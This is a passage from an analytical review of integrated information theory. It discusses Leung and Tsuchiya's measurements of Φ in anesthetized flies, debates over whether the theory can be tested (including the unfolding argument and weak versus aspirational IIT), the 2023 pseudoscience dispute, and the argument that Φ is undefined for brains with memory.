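Φ fell under isoflurane. Using one average per fly in each condition, the drop was significant at p = .013 in a one-tailed test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .027. When the flies were analyzed individually, 12 of the 13 showed a significant drop. An analysis of all the four-channel groups gave a far smaller p-value, but the groups overlap heavily (each channel belongs to 364 of them), so the test with one average per fly is safer to rely on.

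The φ values also fell for subsets of every size. Isoflurane had similar effects when the researchers used lags of 2 or 6 milliseconds, or different thresholds for "on" and "off".

The researchers then tested how reliably each measure could identify a fly's state. For each fly, they trained a standard classifier on seven pairs of epochs, one waking and one anesthetized in each pair, and tested it on the eighth. The IIS was more accurate than Φ by about 9 percentage points (p < .001). The IIS has an advantage because it gives the classifier 15 numbers while Φ gives it one, but the IIS still did better in a separate analysis that penalized the extra numbers.

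A doctor who examines a patient with a brain injury often has no earlier recording for comparison. To imitate this, the researchers trained the classifier on 12 flies and tested it on the thirteenth. Accuracy fell overall, and the IIS's advantage over Φ was less than 1 percentage point and not significant (p = .206). The finding that the IIS identifies arousal better than Φ therefore applies only when the classifier has been trained on the same fly in both states.

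### Unexpected results

Isoflurane disrupts communication between distant parts of the brain, so Leung and colleagues expected it to affect large subsets of channels most. They give the example of two strongly connected pairs, AB and CD, with a weak link between them. If the anesthetic breaks only that link, the φ of each pair can stay high while the φ of all four channels drops to zero.

In the recordings, single channels instead had the highest φ and lost the largest share of it, and the relative loss shrank with each increase in subset size. Single-channel φ also identified a fly's state about as well as Φ did. The researchers suggest that isoflurane may have disrupted what single channels contribute to the rest of the group, or weakened each channel's influence on itself. The second explanation would mean that much of the effect has little to do with integration. They also point out that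 the concept of single-channel φ is not well developed, because a single channel has no parts to separate. But the IIS's accuracy did not depend on the single channels, which generally contributed nothing to Φ. In the two-channel example, A and B each have their strongest causes and effects within themselves, so the cut from B to A does not change those causes and effects.

The researchers expected Φ to be highest in the center of the fly brain, because structures there combine signals from elsewhere. Instead, Φ was slightly higher toward the periphery, although central groups of channels were better for telling the two states apart. The researchers suggest that signals from the many different structures in the center may cancel out in an LFP.

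Leung and colleagues interpret the nonzero Φ across the probe as evidence of feedback throughout the fly brain. Anatomists have found feedback connections even in the outer visual system, and *Isoflurane Impairs Low-Frequency Feedback but Leaves High-Frequency Feedforward Connectivity Intact* (Cohen, van Swinderen and Tsuchiya, 2018) reported feedback in the same flies using Granger causality. But a positive Φ is weak evidence by itself. An epoch has only about 140 readings for each of the 16 states, so the estimated probabilities contain random errors. Because Φ cannot be negative, these errors tend to push it above zero even when there is no feedback.

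### Other explanations for the fall in Φ

Every fly was recorded awake first and anesthetized second, with more than seven minutes between the two recordings. If the probe shifted or the fly weakened during that time, any resulting change in Φ would look like an effect of isoflurane. The flies recovered, which shows they were still alive, but the study did not calculate Φ afterward. The fixed order matters most for the comparison within flies, where all eight waking epochs come from one 18-second stretch and all eight anesthetized epochs from another.

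The study relied on observed transitions, as the calculations of Φ_G and Φ* do, so common input can be mistaken for integration. Leung and colleagues give the example of two flies that receive identical stimulation. Activity in one fly's brain could predict activity in the other's, and an analysis based on Φ could identify the two brains as one system.

IIT 3.0 also assumes that channels do not affect each other at the same instant, which common input can violate. Neighboring channels also share an electrode, so a fluctuation there appears in both at once. Φ_G and Φ* do allow for such simultaneous dependence.

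The theory also requires searching for the set of elements, the spatial scale and the timescale that give the highest Φ. Four binary LFPs and a lag of 4 milliseconds were practical choices, not the result of such a search. Partly for this reason, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, regard all values calculated so far as proxies.

The search over timescales is the easiest part to attempt with LFPs. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, tried it with pairs of channels from the same flies. IIT predicts that Φ is highest at the timescale of experience, probably some number of milliseconds, and lower at shorter and longer ones. The method worked in a simulation of two elements that influenced each other after 10 time steps, with Φ highest at a lag of 10.

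Φ was lower in flies under isoflurane across the timescales tested, so the fall is fairly robust to the choice of timescale. But Φ did not show the peak at an intermediate timescale that the theory predicts. It tended to be highest at short lags when the researchers varied the lag between readings, and at long averaging periods when they averaged the voltage over longer and longer periods. The ratio of waking to anesthetized Φ did peak at about 5 milliseconds when they varied the lag, but not when they varied the averaging period.

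### Simpler measures on fly recordings

A fall in Φ would be more informative if simpler properties of the signal did not also change. Muñoz, Leung and colleagues (2019), in *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, examined the same 13 flies one channel at a time, which rules out any direct measurement of integration between channels. Their measure, statistical complexity, is the amount of information about a signal's past that is needed to predict its future as well as possible. To calculate it, they group together all past sequences that lead to the same predictions and take the entropy of the groups:

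C = −Σ P(Sᵢ) log P(Sᵢ),

where P(Sᵢ) is the probability that the signal is in group i. A series of fair coin tosses has a complexity of zero, because every past leads to the same prediction. A signal that strictly alternates between on and off has two equally likely groups and a complexity of 1 bit.

In one channel of one fly, complexity calculated from the previous 3 milliseconds was 2.96 bits awake and 1.88 bits under isoflurane. Across all flies, the result depended on how much of the past the calculation included. With 2 milliseconds, complexity was higher under isoflurane at some channels. With longer periods, up to 11 milliseconds, it was usually lower, and the reduction was significant at eight of the 15 channels, without correction for the number of tests. The waking signals also differed more from their time-reversed versions on two of three measures. Isoflurane therefore changes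 the structure of signals within single channels as well as the relations between channels.

Leung, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Wakefulness can be distinguished from general anesthesia and sleep in flies*, made a much broader comparison. They calculated about 7,700 features of single-channel signals, using measures from fields as different as economics and medicine. For each feature, they used the original 13 flies to set a threshold between waking and anesthesia. They applied these thresholds to 49 new flies, of which 30 had received isoflurane and 19 had slept. The analysts had received data from only two of the new flies when they fixed their main methods.

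In the original flies, more than 3,000 simple features at one channel identified whether an unfamiliar fly was awake or anesthetized better than chance, and the best was correct 76% of the time. According to the 2025 paper, integrated information had performed about as well as the best of these features, so there is no sign that Φ or the IIS was clearly better than a good single-channel measure at identifying the state of a new fly. When epochs from the same fly were compared, one measure of variability was higher in the waking epoch than in the anesthetized one 94% of the time.

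Most of these successes did not carry over to the new flies. Only 47 features beat chance in every group of flies, all of them at the deepest channel, with average accuracies of roughly 60% to 64%. Even these did not work in every comparison that included flies recovering from the anesthetic. The measure of variability that had been 94% accurate within a fly averaged 68% at the same channel across the datasets. Well-known markers based on complexity or the strength of different frequencies failed as general classifiers, although many still changed in the same direction within individual flies. The typical values of many features differed between groups of flies, even though one laboratory had made all the recordings.

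Most of the 47 features were related to autocorrelation, the similarity between a signal and its own past. Waking signals stayed similar to their past for longer, most clearly at about 30 milliseconds. This may help explain the unexpected result of the 2021 study, because a channel's φ largely reflects how well it predicts itself, and single-channel φ fell most. But the lags differ, and autocorrelation in one channel does not directly explain why Φ fell.

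Leung and colleagues did not calculate Φ or the IIS for the 49 new flies. They also doubt that comparing a four-channel measure with single-channel features would be fair. They propose testing integrated information against more than 250 measures of the relationship between two channels, including correlation and Granger causality, using the same number of channels for each.

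## Which claims of the theory does Tsuchiya think can be tested?

Years before the fly study, Tsuchiya (2016) proposed in *What is it like to be a bat?* that researchers test IIT where people can report their experience, refine it, and only then extend it to cases that nobody can check directly, such as animals that cannot say what they experience. Tsuchiya admits that nobody had directly tested most of the theory's predictions and that some are untestable, but does not list the untestable ones. Tsuchiya still considers it premature to reject IIT on those grounds.

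### From human reports to bats

The title comes from a 1974 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Bats find prey by making sounds and listening to the echoes, and no human knows whether this feels like seeing, like hearing or like nothing. Tsuchiya compares the problem to working out the age of the universe. Nobody saw the universe begin, but people accept cosmologists' figure because the theories behind it have correctly predicted many observations. People could come to trust a theory of consciousness in the same way.

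The tests begin with one's own experience. A theory should explain why a person loses consciousness in dreamless sleep, and why two moments of seeing resemble each other more than either resembles hearing. The next tests involve other people who can report their experiences. Tsuchiya expects unusual experiences to be the most informative here. For example, the theory should be able to use brain data alone to identify people who see colors when they hear sounds. The tests then move to trained animals. Monkeys can signal which of two competing images they see, and researchers mix in trials with an unambiguous image to check that the signals can be trusted. The last tests involve people who cannot report, such as babies and some patients with brain injuries, and then bats.

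For subjects who cannot report, Tsuchiya relies on "no-report" methods, which infer what someone sees from bodily signals such as eye movements. These methods still depend on reports indirectly because, as Kleiner and Hoel (2021) point out in *Falsification and consciousness*, researchers first have to establish that the eye movements correlate with what people say they see.

The bat prediction is that echolocation should feel more like vision if the patterns of integrated information in a bat's echolocation area resemble those in its visual cortex more than those in its auditory cortex, and more like hearing if the reverse is true. If the patterns in the echolocation area are weak, show little variety and lie mostly outside the bat's main integrated system, the bat should feel nothing when it echolocates.

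The only machines in the paper are artificial circuits that doctors might one day attach to a damaged brain. A patient could report how experience changed when the circuit was connected or removed, so this would be another test on humans. Tsuchiya imagines that an artificial "bat" circuit might eventually let a person experience echolocation directly. Tsuchiya does not discuss whether a computer could be conscious.

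The comparison with cosmology makes IIT look more testable than it is. Astronomers can check the age of the universe against the ages of the oldest stars, but there is no second way to measure what a bat feels. The fly study also came earlier than Tsuchiya's sequence calls for, because the flies gave no reports of their experience.

### Similarity as a measure of experience

Tsuchiya says that if the structure of experience does not correspond to the structure of integrated information, the mathematics in the current version of IIT is wrong. To test this, researchers need a description of experience that they can compare with brain data. Similarity judgments like those of the Qualia Structure program can provide one.

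Suppose a participant rates how similar ten pictures look, two at a time, which gives 45 ratings. The researcher then calculates a pattern of integrated information for each picture and measures the distance between the patterns for each pair. If IIT is right about quality, the ratings should predict the distances. For the result to count in favor of IIT, the patterns would also have to match the ratings better than simpler measures of brain activity do.

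Tsuchiya prefers to make such comparisons using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by their relationships to one another. It distinguishes several degrees of sameness, including isomorphism, which is weaker than identity. Two structures are isomorphic if every relationship in one has an exact counterpart in the other. If colors formed a perfectly even circle of similarities, for instance, rotating the circle would leave every similarity unchanged. Even a perfect match would then not show which pattern belonged to red and which to green.

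Leung and Tsuchiya recommend testing the theory by pairing descriptions of the structure of experience with neural recordings. This method only works with subjects who can make judgments about their experience, so support for the theory's claims about bats would have to come from tests on other subjects.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that IIT has a more fundamental problem than a shortage of tests. IIT assigns zero Φ to every purely feedforward network, but a feedforward network can reproduce the behavior of any network with loops, at least for a limited time.

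A unit that switches between on and off whenever it receives a pulse needs a loop, because its next state depends on its present state. For an experiment of three time steps, a network without loops can produce the same output. It holds the three inputs on separate lines and turns on if an odd number of them carried a pulse. A longer experiment needs more lines, but the number is always finite because every experiment ends. "Unfolding" means replacing loops with extra units in this way.

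If a whole brain were unfolded, the feedforward copy would answer every question as the person does, including questions about what it sees. Doerig and colleagues add that scientists cannot use brain activity as an independent sign of consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover. Supporters of IIT can then either accept that the copy is conscious, which makes the theory false, or deny it, in which case no experiment can show that they are right.

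In *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020), Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun defended theories that tie consciousness to causal structure. A blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), quotes and summarizes a draft of the reply. In the draft, the three accept that measurements of input and output alone cannot distinguish the two systems. They argue that researchers can distinguish the systems by their internal workings, after systematically studying how those workings relate to reports of experience. They also argue that many scientific theories make some untestable predictions, and that scientists should judge a theory by its testable ones.

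The point about testable predictions is correct. Even SelfAwarePatterns, whose author sees little merit in IIT, concludes that Doerig and colleagues overstated their case, because not all of IIT's predictions concern unfolded copies. For example, IIT could be right or wrong about human sleep regardless of what it implies about an unfolded copy.

The appeal to internal workings is less successful. Suppose experiments showed that people stop having visual experiences when feedback in the visual cortex is interrupted. A supporter of IIT would conclude that the unfolded copy sees nothing. An opponent would say that interrupting feedback damages the processing that people need in order to see, and that the copy does this processing another way. Both accounts fit the human data, and the copy's answers would be the same either way. The copy is also a harder case than a bat, because a bat gives no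 testimony about its experience, whereas the copy would give the same testimony as a conscious person, and supporters of IIT would have to dismiss it.

Tsuchiya has since argued, with three co-authors, that researchers should build and test theories on humans first, and should not dismiss a theory because of what it implies about very different systems. Researchers could test whether human experience depends on feedback by disrupting it with magnetic stimulation, in volunteers or in themselves, and checking whether the experience changes. Tsuchiya and his co-authors also argue that first-person experience is itself evidence. Proponents of the unfolding argument reply that scientists can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them.

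Kleiner and Hoel show that most current theories of consciousness share this difficulty with IIT. In their account, a test compares a prediction based on a system's internal workings with an inference about its experience, usually based on its reports. If the two are independent, one can replace the system with another that gives the same reports but works differently inside. The prediction can then change while the inference stays the same, so some possible system always contradicts the theory. If the prediction instead depends strictly on the reports, the two can never disagree, and the theory is unfalsifiable. The unfolding argument is therefore a poor reason to prefer one of IIT's rivals, though it remains a problem for IIT.

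### Strong, weak and aspirational IIT

If testing should start with humans, it matters which version of the theory is tested. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues distinguished two versions in *The strength of weak integrated information theory* (2022). Under strong IIT, consciousness is identical to a maximally integrated cause–effect structure, in any physical system. Under weak IIT, researchers look for measures of brain activity that accompany particular aspects of consciousness and help explain them. They don't claim that the measured quantity is consciousness, and so far the approach applies only to nervous systems.

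Under weak IIT, a brain must actually enter many different states to have a rich conscious life, whereas under strong IIT those states only need to be possible.

Mediano and colleagues count existing experiments as tests of weak IIT, because the results can be explained without the full theory. Their main example is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). To calculate it, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response at the scalp and measure how varied it is. PCI reliably falls in dreamless sleep and under anesthesia. They also put Φ* and similar measures under weak IIT, but say the evidence for these is thin and mixed. In one anesthesia study, Φ* fell in one frequency band and rose in all the others.

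Leung and Tsuchiya replied in 2023 that this "weak IIT" is too weak. IIT derives its measures from properties that its supporters find in every experience. Researchers who keep only "information" and "integration" lose that reasoning, and the words can change their meaning. Information might then mean a message that someone else reads, and integration might mean mere correlation. Leung and Tsuchiya therefore divide weak IIT into IIT-inspired work and aspirational-IIT. IIT-inspired work borrows general ideas from the theory but drops its mathematical framework. Aspirational-IIT keeps as much of the framework as is practical, with any compromises stated, and aims to support or refute the theory.

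They agree with Mediano and colleagues that PCI is IIT-inspired. One magnetic pulse is a coarse disturbance, whereas IIT requires setting the system into every possible state, and it is unclear how PCI could describe the contents of an experience. They classify most of the measures Mediano and colleagues list as aspirational. They also present the 2017 human study and the 2021 fly study as aspirational, because both estimated a structure of integrated information and related it to experience or arousal. They are less sure about integrated information decomposition, a method Mediano and colleagues favor for separating the ways parts of a system share information. They think it uses a different notion of integration, so its connection to IIT is unclear.

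The distinction is useful, but the boundary is hard to draw. Leung and Tsuchiya criticize weak IIT for neglecting intrinsicality, the idea that experience exists for the system itself and not for an observer. Yet both of Tsuchiya's studies used the states that an observer happened to record, which Albantakis and colleagues reject because it makes the result depend on the observer. The studies do preserve composition, another neglected property, by calculating values for subsets as well as the whole. They are closer to IIT than PCI is, but they also drop some of the reasoning that PCI drops.

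Compromises also make the theory's claims difficult to refute. Leung and colleagues may be right that the recording method explains the unexpectedly low Φ at the center of the fly brain, but a supporter of IIT could explain away almost any unwelcome result in the same way. An aspirational test could count against the theory only if researchers stated beforehand which results they would blame on the theory and which on the measure.

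### The pseudoscience dispute

In September 2023, more than 100 academics made a harsher charge against IIT, calling it pseudoscience in an open letter. They were responding to publicity around a large experiment that Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues later published in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). The experiment compared predictions of IIT with those of global neuronal workspace theory, which attributes consciousness to activity that spreads widely through long-range connections in the brain. Tononi and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the rival theory, are both co-authors, but Tsuchiya is not.

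According to The New York Times (2025), the critics argued that the experiment had not tested the fundamental aspects of IIT. They also objected that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious. They explained their case further in a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025.

Tsuchiya, Oizumi and Haun were among those who signed the response in the same journal, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2025). The signatories maintain that IIT accounts for the presence and quality of consciousness in "objective, testable terms". They blame the accusation on a crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness by the computations or functions a system performs. Their claim of testability is more confident than Tsuchiya's 2016 remark that some predictions are untestable, but the two are compatible if "testable" refers to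 the theory's central claims about humans.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than the word "pseudoscience" suggests. Leung and Tsuchiya had written that research had focused on measures inspired by IIT instead of testing the theory directly. But an untested claim may still be testable, and Mediano and colleagues, who doubt much of strong IIT, give an example. Under IIT, silent neurons contribute to an experience if they are able to fire, but not if they have been disabled. Disabling them should therefore change the experience, even though their activity stays the same. Most neuroscientists would not expect that, so a positive result would be impressive, though it would support only one part of the theory.

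Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examine the charge in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and try to draw constructive lessons from the dispute. Seth also co-wrote the 2022 paper on weak IIT and the most serious recent criticism of its measures.

### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues made that criticism in April 2026, arguing that Φ has no defined value for a brain. IIT's formulas need the probability of each next state given only the present state. In a system with memory, the present state is not enough to determine that probability.

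A unit that repeats the cycle on, on, off, off will stay on if it has just turned on, and will turn off if it has been on for two steps. The probability that it will be on next, given that it is on now, therefore depends on how often each history occurs. In an undisturbed recording that probability is one half, but IIT does not use observed frequencies. It weights present states equally, which provides no rule for weighting the histories that led to them.

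In this example, treating the last two readings together as the state would solve the problem, but brains have much longer memories. Barrett and colleagues report that giving equal weight to all possible histories does not always work either, because in some systems the result never settles as one includes more of the past. The fly recordings probably have memory too. An on–off signal whose next state depended only on its present one would have a statistical complexity of at most 1 bit, and the waking channel that Muñoz and colleagues used as an example was well above that. Four channels together, read 4 milliseconds apart, may have less memory than that single channel.

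Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has approximated the Φ of a brain. An approximation requires two well-defined quantities and a limit on how far apart they can be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates the path of a rocket because physicists can calculate how much it differs from Einstein's. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for the standard of living, because no formula connects the two. In the bat paper, Tsuchiya called the measures that his group and others used "gross approximations", but by this standard they are proxies.

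Barrett and colleagues add that such measures typically reflect at most two of the six properties IIT starts from. This seems too harsh on the fly study, which also calculated causes, effects and the contributions of subsets. However, the software calculated Φ for a table of transitions among four on–off channels, so the value may be exact for the table and still have no known relation to the fly's Φ.

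In their 2023 reply to Mediano and colleagues, Leung and Tsuchiya did not answer the memory objection raised in the original paper. They could accept the word "proxy" without giving up their program, since they never claimed that its measures were exact. But they define aspirational-IIT by how closely it follows the theory, and a measure cannot approximate a value of Φ that does not exist. Until someone repairs the definition of Φ, they can claim to follow IIT's reasoning but not to approximate its values.

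Researchers can still use proxies to test predictions about order, such as whether integrated information is higher in wakefulness than under anesthesia, if the proxies rise and fall with integrated information. They can check whether a proxy does so only in small artificial systems where the theory's own Φ is defined, as Nilsen and colleagues did for Φ*.

Tsuchiya's emphasis on quality suggests another way to test the theory. Barrett and colleagues credit IIT with explaining, without calculating Φ, how certain experiences could arise from particular kinds of wiring. In a grid of connected units, the groups that cannot be divided without cutting a connection overlap in the same way as regions of the visual field. A one-way chain of units gives a structure with a direction, which IIT's supporters link to the feeling that time flows. Researchers could compare such structures with people's judgments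 of how far apart two points appear. But the derivations apply to simplified networks without memory, and applying them to a person would require knowing the wiring of the relevant cortex in far more detail than surface electrodes can provide.
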